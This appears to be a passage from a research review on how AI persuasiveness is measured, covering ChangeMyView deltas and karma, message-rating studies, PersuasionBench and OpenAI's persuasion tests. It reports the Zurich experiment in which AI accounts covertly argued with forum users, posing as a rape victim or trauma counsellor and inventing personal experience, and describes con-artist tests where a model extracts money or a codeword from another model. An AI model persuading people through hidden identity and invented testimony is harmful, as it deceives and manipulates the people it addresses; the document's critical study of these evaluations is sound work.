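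Karma may also distinguish attempts at persuasion from chatter, but not strong arguments from weak ones. Long threads contain jokes, side disputes between bystanders and the poster's own replies. Few of these will get many votes, and almost none could win a delta. If these comments make up much of the lower half, they increase the 3.7 ratio. A fairer test would compare karma only among direct replies to the post, which all have to challenge it.

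Deltas can also raise karma directly. A poster who has just changed their mind is likely to upvote the comment responsible, and where the median karma is one, that single vote puts the comment above the median. Later readers can then see the delta and may upvote the comment because it has already succeeded. Ruling this out would require each comment's karma just before it received its delta, but Wei and colleagues used final scores.

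Karma could match the poster's deltas poorly and still be a decent measure of persuasion in the wider audience. A delta usually records the reaction of one person, who may be unusual, while dozens of bystanders may have voted. Perhaps some of them upvoted a comment because it changed *their* minds. The forum's data can't show whether they did, because nobody recorded what the voters believed before and after reading.

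### What a delta misses

A delta exists only if the person who changed their mind chooses to report it. Dutta and colleagues point out that someone may be persuaded and leave without saying so. When several people have argued with a poster, outsiders can't tell which argument worked unless the poster tells them.

A delta doesn't show how much a poster's view changed, because the forum awards one for a small exception as well as for a complete reversal. *Change My View?* distinguishes posters who abandon their view, posters who modify it and posters who only concede a good point. An experiment that measures attitudes directly can also detect shifts too small to earn a delta. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found an average shift of only 0.034 standard deviations. A delta also doesn't show whether the new view lasted, since DeltaBot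 doesn't follow up with posters later.

The people who award deltas chose to post an opinion and invited others to argue against it, and they probably hold it less firmly than most people who share it. *Change My View?* also reports that polarising political topics and issues from outside the West are under-represented on the forum. A high rate of deltas there is therefore weak evidence of how well an argument would persuade someone who didn't ask to hear it.

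Some deltas depend on who is talking to whom. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) found that comments with deltas tended to come from people whose values were already closer to the poster's. It also found that people who took part in more threads were more likely to be among those with the most deltas, so a large total can reflect persistence as much as skill.

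Courtesy may also help win deltas. In the statistical model in *Change My View?*, conceding a point and showing empathy predicted more deltas, while attacking the poster's assumptions predicted fewer. Perhaps people listen more carefully to someone who concedes a point. They may also feel they should concede something in return, and a delta is an easy way to do that.

### The University of Zurich experiment

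These weaknesses matter more when researchers use deltas to score AI. OpenAI has tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's data. From November 2024 to March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich had AI-controlled accounts argue with the forum's users without telling them.

The team's own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes the method. The researchers selected posts that a model could answer without knowing about events after 2023, and randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions:

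- **Generic:** the models saw only the post.
- **Personalised:** the models also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
- **Community-aligned:** a version of GPT-4o, fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas, wrote the reply.

For each post, the system produced 16 candidate replies, and a language model judged them in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winner for harmful content. The account then posted it after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes.

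The summary covers 1,061 posts. The researchers discarded those that later disappeared from the forum, which left 478.

| Who wrote the comment | Share with a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI, community-aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The researchers concluded that the AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. That comparison is the weakest part of the study, because they did not randomly assign posts to human and AI writers. The AI replied to posts the team had chosen as suitable, soon after they appeared, with the best of 16 drafts. The human figure covers direct replies from anyone, including people who arrived late or made little effort. The researchers report that their results held when they accounted for the timing of comments. The personalised AI also outperformed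 about 99% of individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year.

Discarding more than half of the posts could also have distorted the rates, if people were more likely to delete a post when the argument went badly for the AI. But this can't easily explain the whole gap. If the three conditions were equal in size, about 70 of the 478 comments won a delta. Even if none of the 583 discarded posts had produced one, the AI's overall rate would be 6.6%, still more than twice the human rate.

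Comparisons between the AI conditions are more trustworthy, because the researchers did randomise those. Personalisation made no clear difference. The model trained on successful comments did worse than the generic condition, although the two confidence intervals overlap slightly. It may have learned the forum's style from comments that had won deltas without learning what made their arguments work. However, the other two conditions used a mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, so the difference could also come from the choice of models.

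The accounts also gained more than 10,000 karma. The summary gives only this total, so it doesn't show whether the condition with the most deltas also had the most karma, or whether the comments that changed minds were the ones that bystanders liked.

It is also unclear what the posters were responding to. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to classify 1,532 of the AI comments after the comments were made public. About 43% adopted a personal identity, and 65% appealed to first-hand experience, which was invented. A poster who gave a delta to an AI claiming to be a trauma counsellor may have been persuaded by testimony they would have dismissed had they known an AI wrote it. As with an author's reputation, an evaluator can't credit that influence to the argument itself. Some forum members also doubted that the researchers could know the posters were human.

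The forum's moderators published their objections in April 2025, and AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces them. The forum bans undisclosed AI, and the moderators would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. They objected that the team had profiled people without consent and that its accounts had posed as, among others, a rape victim and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. They also said the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments in their approved plan to personalised ones without consulting the ethics commission. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users scrapped study after backlash*, the researchers falsely told the models that users had given informed consent.

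The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. Critics were not convinced. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Sara Gilbert, research director at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asking whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. People who suspect a bot may stop giving deltas to arguments that would once have persuaded them, which would make deltas a less reliable measure of persuasion.

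The university's ethics commission issued a formal warning to the lead researcher but considered the risks minimal and saw no grounds for suppressing the results. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the ethics committee had earlier called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and follow Reddit's rules. The university also said the lead researcher had left before the experiment began and that responsibility lay with the researchers.

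The team later apologised and took its preliminary findings offline. Reddit banned the accounts, and the university told 404 Media that the researchers had decided not to publish (*Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*). Outsiders can still read the released comments, but the archive doesn't identify the model or condition behind each one, as Jaidka and Ahmed note, so they can't use it to check the delta rates for the three conditions.

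## Do messages that people rate as persuasive persuade more?

Public health agencies faced this question long before AI developers did. An agency often shows several anti-smoking adverts to a sample of smokers before paying to broadcast one. It asks how convincing each advert is and broadcasts the one rated highest. These ratings measure *perceived persuasiveness*. *Actual persuasiveness* is how far a message changes attitudes, intentions or behaviour, compared with a control or with another message. Researchers can measure it by randomly assigning people to different messages, without relying on anyone choosing to award a delta. Researchers have disagreed for nearly 20 years about how well perceived persuasiveness predicts actual persuasiveness.

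### The case for ratings

Campaign researchers used ratings for years without checking that they were valid. Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, combined 40 correlations between people's ratings of a message's effectiveness and their attitudes. The average correlation was 0.41 after correcting for unreliable measurement. They concluded that ratings are useful for developing campaigns, but warned that people's judgements of effectiveness might be biased.

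A correlation between ratings and attitude change doesn't show which causes the other. People may change their attitude because they find a message strong, or they may find it strong because it has already persuaded them. Dillard, Shen and Vail (2007), in *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?*, compared these explanations in five studies, and the data favoured the first each time. But at least two of the studies measured everything at one point in time, which makes it hard to rule out a third factor, such as people's prior beliefs, that raises both the rating and the attitude.

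Other researchers followed people for longer. Noar and colleagues combined six studies of tobacco education messages and found that people's ratings of the messages correlated at 0.26 with their later intentions to quit and at 0.20 with actually quitting. *Perceived Effectiveness of Antismoking Ads and Association with Quit Attempts Among Smokers* (Davis, Duke and colleagues, 2016) linked smokers' ratings of adverts from a national campaign to their attempts to quit.

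These results consistently show that people who rate a message as persuasive are more likely to agree with and act on it. An agency choosing between adverts instead needs to know whether the one with the higher average rating will have the larger effect.

### How often the higher-rated message wins

In 2018, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 comparisons between two messages for which researchers had recorded both persuasiveness ratings and actual effects. The higher-rated message was more effective in 58% of the comparisons, which O'Keefe reported was not significantly different from chance.

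The result is close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. At 58% accuracy, the ratings were right for 87 or 88 of the 151 pairs. If the pairs were independent coin tosses, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time for 87 and 5% for 88. But many pairs probably shared a message. A study that tests four messages supplies six pairs, and a lucky result for one message affects three of them. The pairs therefore contain less information than 151 coin tosses, which supports O'Keefe's caution.

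He also calculated the rank correlation between messages' average ratings and their average effects within each of 35 studies. This is a *message-level correlation* because each data point is a message, not a person. The mean correlation was −0.053, practically zero. This can be consistent with the 58% figure because counting pairs gives more weight to studies with many messages, while averaging correlations weights every study equally. In a study with only two messages, the correlation is 1 if the higher-rated message had the larger effect and −1 if it didn't. If all 35 studies had been like that, a mean of −0.053 would imply that the higher-rated message had the larger effect in 47% of them.

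To compare 58% with the correlations that other researchers report, it helps to convert one into the other. Suppose messages' ratings and effects follow a bivariate normal distribution (the two-variable version of the bell curve) with correlation ρ. For two messages picked at random, the difference in ratings and the difference in effects then also have correlation ρ. One can picture these two differences as the shadows that a randomly pointing arrow casts on two lines, where the cosine of the angle between the lines is ρ. The shadows have opposite signs when the arrow falls in either of two wedges, each as wide as that angle. The chance of disagreement is therefore arccos(ρ)/π, and the chance *P* that ratings pick the more effective message is

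*P* = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, which gives ρ = sin(π(*P* − 1/2))

*P* is 50% when there is no correlation and 100% when the correlation is perfect. O'Keefe's 58% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25. The correlation of 0.41 from Dillard and colleagues describes people rather than messages, so it can't be converted to a success rate in this way. If it did describe messages, it would correspond to picking the better message only 63% of the time.

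Sampling noise makes ratings look worse at predicting persuasion than they are, because an experiment may misidentify the more persuasive message. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, cite a review of 206 average effects in persuasion research. The median effect was *r* = 0.11, or about 0.22 standard deviations. If two messages differ by that much and 50 people see each one, the better message will score higher in the experiment about 87% of the time. If the difference is half as large, that falls to about 71%.

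A perfect set of ratings would then appear to be right in 87% or 71% of pairs. An observed 58% would mean that the ratings were actually right in about 61% or 69% of pairs, respectively, a correlation of 0.34 or 0.56. O'Keefe's review therefore shows that ratings performed poorly in the available experiments, but not that they are worthless, since some of the poor performance may be due to the experiments themselves.

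### Why a correlation across people can't rank messages

O'Keefe later argued that the correlations in favour of ratings, however strong, were the wrong kind of evidence. He illustrated this with invented scores for 12 people, each of whom sees one of three messages. The first number in each pair below is the person's rating of the message, and the second is how much it persuaded them.

| Message | Scores of its four readers | Average rating | Average effect |
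|---|---|---|---|
| A | (52, 48), (62, 58), (72, 68), (82, 78) | 67 | 63 |
| B | (50, 50), (60, 60), (70, 70), (80, 80) | 65 | 65 |
| C | (48, 52), (58, 62), (68, 72), (78, 82) | 63 | 67 |

Ratings and effects correlate at 0.96 across the 12 people but at −1.00 across the three messages, so an agency that chose the highest-rated message would choose the least effective one.

This happens because readers of the same message differ far more than the messages do. Differences between readers contribute 125 to the covariance of the two scores, and differences between messages contribute −2.67, for a total of 122.33. Dividing this by the variance of each score, 127.67, gives a correlation of 0.96. Across messages, the two scores move in opposite directions, but the effect is too small to noticeably lower the correlation.

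Real ratings can have a similar structure. Stafford's *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* replots data from a study of personalised political adverts. People differed enormously in how persuasive they found the adverts in general, but the adverts differed much less from one another in how persuasive people rated them.

In *Message-level Claims Require Message-level Data Analyses* (2024), O'Keefe shows that researchers make the same mistake about emotions. One meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.54 between people's feelings of guilt and their health attitudes and intentions, and concluded that making people feel guilty is a powerful tool for public health. Yet an experiment that compared messages that aroused more or less guilt found no difference in attitudes or intentions. O'Keefe had made the mistake himself in a 2018 review, which said that a strong correlation in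 data combined across messages would show that ratings can rank the messages. He later quoted that passage as an especially clear example of the error.

His invented scores show only that the two correlations can diverge. The 58% and the near-zero average across 35 studies are better evidence of whether they usually do. But the example explains how those figures can coexist with a 0.41 correlation across people, and why a larger study of the same kind wouldn't resolve the dispute.

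O'Keefe also suggested why people's ratings of messages might predict their behaviour even if the messages had no effect. A smoker who has already set a date to quit might find an anti-smoking advert convincing and then quit as planned. A committed smoker might find the same advert stupid and keep smoking. Their ratings would predict who quits, although the advert influenced neither of them.

Many studies fit this account. Non-smokers tend to rate anti-smoking messages as more effective than smokers do, and people who have had the HPV vaccine rate messages promoting it more highly than people who haven't. In one study, people at high risk of drug use gave low ratings to all kinds of anti-drug messages. If O'Keefe is right, a rating often measures how close the rater already was to the message's conclusion, much as an upvote on r/ChangeMyView can mean only that a bystander agrees. The message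 may also have a real effect, but a correlation across people can't separate that effect from the raters' existing views.

### The replies

Three groups of researchers replied to O'Keefe's review in 2018, and all defended ratings. Answering his objection about messages requires an average rating and a separately measured effect for each of several messages.

Joseph Cappella argued that ratings are a reliable, valid and efficient measure of persuasiveness. In an earlier study, he and two colleagues had shown each participant four anti-smoking adverts drawn at random from a set of 100, then asked about intentions to quit. O'Keefe objected that this can't show which advert persuaded people, since each person had seen four before answering. That slightly overstates the problem, because the adverts were chosen at random and a regression could in principle estimate each one's effect, though with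 100 adverts it would need a very large sample. The correlation between people's ratings and their intentions still doesn't show which adverts were more persuasive.

Davis and Duke (2018), in *Evidence of the real-world effectiveness of public health media campaigns*, cited the success of actual campaigns in support of using ratings to choose adverts. But even when an agency chooses its adverts by their ratings, a successful campaign shows only that those adverts were better than no adverts. The adverts that the agency rejected might have worked just as well, and nobody can check because they never aired.

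The six tobacco studies that Noar and colleagues averaged have the advantage of following people over time, so the ratings came before the quitting. But the smoker who has set a date to quit would also rate a message highly first and quit later. O'Keefe's objection is to what the researchers correlated, so a longer delay between the rating and the outcome doesn't answer it.

A randomised trial by Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues (2024), *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness*, comes closer. Over three weeks, 1,514 American adolescents watched either adverts from The Real Cost, a vaping prevention campaign, or control videos. The researchers asked them about *message perceptions*, which concern how well a video attracts and holds attention and makes people think. They also asked about *effects perceptions*, which concern a video's potential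 to influence the viewer's own behaviour. In an anti-smoking study, for example, an effects question might be whether an advert makes the viewer want to quit.

The adverts got higher ratings than the control videos on both scales, message perceptions and effects perceptions, and the adolescents who watched them ended up less susceptible to vaping. Ratings at the first visit also predicted susceptibility at the last. In a mediation analysis, effects perceptions accounted for the whole effect of the adverts on susceptibility (an indirect effect of −0.30), while message perceptions accounted for only a small part of it (−0.04).

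Because the researchers randomly assigned the videos, this is message-level evidence, but it comes from one easy comparison. Ratings that distinguish a vaping prevention advert from a control video may still not distinguish a good prevention advert from a mediocre one, which is what an agency needs. The analysis of the path also depends on ratings that nobody randomised, so adolescents who already disliked vaping could account for some of the link. The difference between the two scales still suggests that asking people how a message affects them is better than asking whether it is a good message, though asking whether an advert puts you off vaping is already close to asking whether you might vape.

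### Forecasts by professionals

In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) tested whether people with political experience judge persuasion better than ordinary viewers do. They used 172 messages from campaigns for or against positions on 21 political issues. One message argued for legalising marijuana by citing a poll in which 66% of Americans supported it.

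Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 23,167 people to groups that saw messages on three issues or to a control group that saw none. They then asked everyone's opinion on the issues and compared the groups to estimate each message's effect. Separately, 1,524 people who worked for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy organisations and 21,247 members of the public predicted the effects. Of the professionals, 91% said they were directly involved in developing messages.

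The professionals and the public both did barely better than chance. The public greatly overestimated the messages' effects, but once the researchers allowed for that, the professionals had no meaningful advantage. More experienced professionals and those who considered themselves experts on the issue did no better than the others. Stafford, summarising an interview with Broockman, adds that the professionals also disagreed with one another, so they had no shared theory of what works, even a mistaken one.

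Unlike most defences of ratings, this evidence is about individual messages, but it has two limits. The first is that the estimated effects were imprecise, because the experiment produced 67,215 answers, fewer than 400 per message even including the control group's. Even someone who knew each message's true effect would have got some comparisons wrong. This imprecision would also shrink any measured gap in accuracy between professionals and the public, though 22,763 professional predictions should have been enough to reveal a large one.

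The other limit is that an agency testing adverts uses the average of many ratings, which can be much more accurate than the individual ratings. Suppose a single professional's predictions correlate with the true effects at only 0.10, and different professionals' errors are unrelated. With about 130 predictions per message, roughly the number in this study, the average would correlate with the true effects at about 0.76. O'Keefe's review compared average ratings with effects, and its poor results suggest that real averages are much less accurate than this. Presumably many of the raters' errors are shared, as when everyone overrates the same confident tone.

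Forecasters have done better in other studies. In *Politicizing mask-wearing* (2022), 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople predicted how seven messages would affect Republicans' and Democrats' willingness to wear masks, compared with a baseline message. The predictions correlated with the results, and academics and practitioners were both more accurate than laypeople, but every group overestimated the effects. *Academics are more specific and practitioners more sensitive* compared 14,076 forecasts with the results of an experiment on 32,059 people, which tested 75 possible effects of interventions on outcomes such as support for partisan violence. Experts again outperformed the public. Academics were better at recognising interventions that didn't work, and practitioners at identifying those that worked best.

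So expertise sometimes helps. The results may differ because interventions that work in different ways are easier to tell apart than short political messages on the same side of an issue. Persuasion evaluations that ask raters to compare similar arguments are closer to Broockman and colleagues' task.

### Choosing COVID-19 messages by their ratings

Pink, Stagnaro and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors early in the COVID-19 pandemic*, followed the whole procedure an agency would use. In the spring of 2020, each of 1,596 people rated the persuasiveness of ten short messages urging people to stay at home, on a scale from 1 to 9. The messages came from a set of 56, of which 31 were based on persuasion research and 25 came from a pool written by members of the public. The researchers then tested whether four of the top-rated messages raised people's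 intentions to take precautions.

The researchers compared the other messages with a plain one that described the virus and asked people to stay at home. In Study 1, people who read this message or most of the others reported larger increases in their intentions than people who read nothing. The table shows how the four chosen messages compared with the plain one.

| Message | Rating advantage (points out of 9) | Study 1: advantage in intentions | Study 2: advantage in intentions (100-point scale) |
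|---|---|---|---|
| Repay health workers for their sacrifices | 0.54 | 0.01 | 2.5 |
| Keep hospitals from being overwhelmed | 0.46 | 0.07 | 1.8 |
| The story of a seriously ill 26-year-old | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| Protect vulnerable people | 0.29 | 0.03 | 1.1 |

The standard errors of the advantages are about 0.05 in Study 1 and 1.1 in Study 2, because the studies use different scales. Of the eight advantages in intentions, only the 2.5 points for the message about health workers was statistically significant. When Pink and colleagues repeated that comparison two weeks later with 568 people, the message did 0.8 points worse than the standard one, a difference well within what chance could produce. They concluded that none of the messages consistently outperformed the standard one.

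However, the estimates don't clearly show that ratings fail to predict persuasion. The five messages, including the standard one, form ten pairs. The ratings put six of these pairs in the right order in Study 1 and nine in Study 2. These counts overstate how well the ratings did, because all four chosen messages share one comparison group in each study. If the people who read the standard message happened to be slightly harder to persuade, all four would look more persuasive than they were.

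The larger problem is that the experiments were too small to distinguish useful ratings from useless ones. Tappin and Hewitt (2024), in *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response*, reviewed earlier studies and estimated that the average health message shifts attitudes or intentions by about 0.10 standard deviations. Their best guess was that the standard deviation of effects across messages is 40% of that average, or 0.04. If these figures are right and ratings predicted effects perfectly, the top-rated of 56 messages would beat an average message by about 0.09 standard deviations. If ratings correlated with effects at 0.25, the difference would be about 0.02.

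Pink and colleagues designed their studies to detect differences of 0.2 to 0.3. They compared the top-rated messages with a standard message that had also been rated higher than many of the 56, which would make the expected difference even smaller. The studies are therefore good evidence that an agency gains little by picking the top-rated short message when people already see a lot of other information, but weak evidence about whether higher-rated messages tend to persuade more.

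Ratings are tempting because differences in actual persuasion are hard to detect. By the same estimates, two health messages picked at random would typically differ in effect by about 0.045 standard deviations, and an experiment would need about 7,700 people per message to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

### Attitudes and intentions as substitutes for behaviour

Experimenters can rarely observe whether participants later stop smoking or get vaccinated, so they usually ask about attitudes or intentions. These are also self-reports, so they might not predict behaviour either. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (O'Keefe, 2021) tested this by comparing effects within 317 studies of 22 ways to vary a message. The messages' relative effectiveness was much the same whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour, and intentions predicted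 behaviour especially well.

Ratings look poor by comparison, since the higher-rated message was the more effective one in only 58% of pairs. But chance errors may explain some of the difference. They reduce agreement between ratings and effects that come from different people, because the errors are unrelated, but can increase agreement when the same participants report their attitudes and then their behaviour. If one group happens to have more people who were already willing to change, it will score higher on both measures, even if its message had no effect. Attitudes and intentions may therefore track behaviour less closely than these studies suggest, while the 58% for ratings is more likely to be too low.

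The attitudes and intentions that O'Keefe compared with behaviour concern the subject of the message, such as smoking, not the message itself. Researchers sometimes confuse the two. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) measured the persuasiveness of political adverts with a scale that included whether people liked the advert and would click on its link. The paper defended the scale by citing the vaping trial and by saying that attitudes and intentions are reliable indicators of a message's persuasiveness. But liking an advert is an attitude towards the advert, and a voter can like it and click on its link without changing their view of the policy. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (2025) makes the same point about research on AI-written messages.

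Even a well-measured change in intentions may not match a message's effect outside a survey. Tappin and Hewitt looked for studies that had tested the same messages in a survey experiment and in the field, and found only a handful. Their best guess is that effects in the two settings correlate at 0.50, with a pessimistic value of 0.20 and an optimistic value of 0.80. By the formula above, the message with the larger true effect in a survey would also have the larger effect in the field in about 67% of pairs, with a range from 56% to 80%. They estimate that testing messages this way would still probably be worth the money for a campaign with a typical budget of $105,000, because an agency can gain from choosing the message that is more likely to be best, even if it isn't sure.

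## What have AI persuasion tests built on likes and raters measured?

AI companies release new models every few months, and measuring how many people each one persuades would take thousands of participants. Some developers and researchers have therefore built cheaper tests that treat likes or outside raters' scores as a measure of persuasion.

### PersuasionBench

Singh, Singla and colleagues (2025) used likes to build PersuasionBench, which they present in *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*. They collected tweets that companies and other organisations had posted since 2015 and found 1.57 million pairs of similar tweets. In each pair, the same account had posted both tweets within 45 days of each other, and one had received far more likes. They labelled that tweet "more persuasive" and the other "less persuasive".

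Comparing tweets from the same account removes a large source of error, which is the account's popularity. A global brand gets more likes than a small charity whatever it writes, so a model trained on unmatched tweets would mostly learn which accounts are popular. Singh and colleagues also removed news accounts and accounts that posted more than ten times a day. After this filtering, the hour and weekday of posting explained about 1.3% of the variation in an account's likes, down from 11%. Hashtags, emojis and positive or negative tone didn't explain the differences within pairs.

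However, two tweets can use similar words about different things. In one pair, posted less than three weeks apart, Greenpeace New Zealand celebrated two wins for the oceans. The first tweet, whose hashtags refer to a ban on plastic bags, got 14 likes, and the second, about seabed mining, got 356. Followers may have cared more about the second victory. In another pair, the tweets advertise different graphics cards, and one got 9 likes while the other got 304.

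The benchmark also doesn't record how many people saw each tweet. If 2,000 people saw Greenpeace's first tweet and 50,000 saw the second, about 0.7% of viewers liked each one. A popular account may have shared the second tweet, or Twitter's algorithm may have shown it to more people. No one knows whether either tweet changed what its readers believed or bought. Most people who follow Greenpeace probably opposed seabed mining already, so their likes may only show that they agreed.

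In the first of two main tests, Singh and colleagues asked language models to pick the tweet in each pair with more likes. GPT-4o was right about 57% of the time without examples, compared with 50% for guessing. A much smaller model they had trained on other pairs was right about 77% of the time, even for companies it had not encountered in training. So a tweet's content helps predict its likes, though some of what the model learned may be which news and products are popular.

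In the second test, models rewrote the less-liked tweet to make it more appealing. Without posting the rewrites, the researchers trained another language model to predict likes and used it to compare the rewrites with one another and with the originals. They converted its judgments into Elo ratings, which come from chess and use the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. A writer rated *d* points below an opponent has a 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)) chance of winning.

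| Writer | Elo rating | Chance of beating the more-liked human tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Human, more-liked tweet | 1357 | – |
| Singh and colleagues' trained model | 1304 | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 1251 | 35% |
| GPT-4 | 1213 | 30% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1092 | 18% |
| Human, less-liked tweet | 979 | 10% |

Singh and colleagues describe the GPT-4o result as a 64% chance that the best human marketer would win. (In their abstract, they mistakenly report that GPT-4o loses only 36% of the time.) No marketer took part in the test. The "best human marketer" is the more-liked tweet from each pair, and a tweet wins when the judge expects it to get more likes.

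The researchers also concluded that laws based on the computing power used to train a model could miss small but persuasive models, since their own small model had beaten GPT-4o. That may be true, but the contest favoured their model. It and the judge were both versions of the language model Vicuna-1.5-13B, trained on the same kind of data, so they had probably learned similar patterns in what gets likes. The judge also picked the wrong tweet in almost one in five of the original pairs, even though its training data had included them.

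Singh and colleagues anticipated the objection that they were measuring engagement, and replied that models ranked similarly on PersuasionBench and on other persuasion tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.69. But most of these tasks also involve attention or approval. In one, models predicted views and reading time for a company's blog posts, and in another, whether people would upvote AI-written captions for their own social media posts.

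In one task, models did predict opinions, specifically how much people would support a claim after reading an AI's argument for it. The trained model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.47 with people's answers, compared with 0.07 for the model it was based on. But the prompt included each person's opinion from before they read the argument. A single argument rarely changes people's opinions much, so a model could do well by repeating the earlier opinion, without any ability to predict persuasion.

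### OpenAI's ChangeMyView test

OpenAI used posts from r/ChangeMyView but had outside evaluators score the replies. In the system card for its model o3-mini, a safety report published in January 2025, OpenAI (2025) describes the procedure:

1. OpenAI collected posts from the forum, along with persuasive replies that people had written.
2. Its models wrote their own replies to the posts.
3. Human evaluators read a post with either a human or an AI reply and graded the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5.
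4. After collecting 3,000 evaluations, OpenAI calculated the chance that a randomly chosen AI reply had a higher grade than a randomly chosen human one. It called this the model's percentile.

GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all scored between about 80% and 90%. A model would score in this range if, for example, 70% of its replies got a 4 and the rest got a 3, while half of the human replies got a 3 and half got a 2. An AI reply with a 4 would always score higher than the human reply, and one with a 3 would score higher half the time, so the model's percentile would be 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 85%.

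An 85th-percentile score ranks the model's replies against human replies and doesn't measure how many people they would persuade. Suppose AI replies would persuade 3% of posters and human replies 2%, and evaluators usually graded the AI replies higher. The model could reach the 85th percentile even though 97% of posters would keep their view. It could get the same score if the rates were 60% and 40%, or if its replies were no more persuasive than human ones and evaluators just preferred the model's style.

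OpenAI describes the test as an attempt to measure persuasiveness directly. But the evaluators were judging the AI's replies on behalf of the people who had written the posts, who never saw those replies.

### Side-by-side messages and simulated victims

The same system card describes a test of political writing. People read two short messages from different OpenAI models and picked the one they found more persuasive, as if they had come across both on social media. The models had received the same prompt, which might call for sarcasm, logical argument or something likely to go viral. Both messages supported the same side, so readers couldn't favour one just because they agreed with its position.

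GPT-4o did better than o3-mini, and o1 beat GPT-4o 53.3% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The test had no control group, and one message can win a comparison even if neither persuades anyone, so the results can't show whether any of the messages would have changed a reader's mind.

OpenAI also ran two tests that did record an outcome, but the target was another AI. In MakeMePay, a model playing a con artist tried to get money from GPT-4o, which had been told it had just received $100. A version of o3-mini without the final safety training got a payment in 79% of conversations but collected only 9% of the money available. In MakeMeSay, the same version tricked GPT-4o into saying a secret codeword 73% of the time. These results don't depend on anyone's preferences, but GPT-4o may be easier or harder to fool than a person.

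### From test scores to a risk rating

These tests mattered because they could affect whether OpenAI released a model. In the first version of the Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe AI risks, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the test results and rated each risk as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could not release a model that was still rated high after safety measures.

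The group rated o3-mini medium risk for persuasion. OpenAI explained that the model wrote about as persuasively as people but did not outperform top human writers. It added that no model had shown clearly superhuman performance, meaning a score well above the 95th percentile, on the ChangeMyView test.

A percentile is a poor measure of this risk. A new model could move from the 85th percentile to the 99th by writing in a style evaluators like, without changing any more minds. A model could also do serious harm at the 85th percentile, because it can write to millions of people for very little money.

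In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which now tracks three other kinds of capability. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the company would no longer specifically evaluate how persuasive its models are.

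Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who suggested that OpenAI may now see persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, objected in his *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion was not even on the new list of risks for further research. He had considered its inclusion a strength of the first version because other companies' frameworks left it out.

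The old tests were weak evidence of how many minds a model could change, so dropping them loses less information than it might seem. But the company was meant to learn from the tests, before release, whether a new model was much more persuasive than the last one. The new measures don't replace that, because investigators can only find people who are already using a model for propaganda.

### Crowdworkers and replies that had already worked

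OpenAI's evaluators compared AI replies with human replies that OpenAI described only as persuasive. *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2025) set a clearer standard by using human comments from exchanges that had won a delta. For each of 100 posts, it paired one of these comments with a new reply by GPT-3.5, now a very old model. Three crowdworkers then judged which reply was more likely to change the poster's view. The majority chose GPT-3.5's reply in 83% of cases.

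The crowdworkers agreed closely with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.79, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But the posts dated from before 2016 and the people who wrote them never saw GPT-3.5's replies, so nobody knows whether the crowdworkers were right that those replies were better. Dönmez and Falenska acknowledge that the crowdworkers could only speculate about what would persuade someone else.

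There are some reasons to doubt the crowdworkers' choices. Sharing knowledge was the feature of human comments most strongly associated with deltas, yet the crowdworkers preferred GPT-3.5 about as often whether or not the human comment shared knowledge. Nearly all of GPT-3.5's replies expressed trust in the poster, often with a phrase like the one in the paper's title, while few of the successful human comments did. The crowdworkers may have rewarded courtesy that mattered less to the posters.

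The comparison may also have been unfair to the human writers. When someone won a delta after several messages, Dönmez and Falenska counted all of that person's earlier comments in the exchange as successful. Some crowdworkers may therefore have compared a complete reply from GPT-3.5 with one part of a longer conversation.

Agreement with the replies also seems to have played a role. For 42 posts, the crowdworkers agreed with only one of the two replies, and they chose that reply in 37 cases. But they also tended to prefer GPT-3.5 when they agreed with both replies or with neither, so agreement can't fully explain the result.

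### Language models as judges

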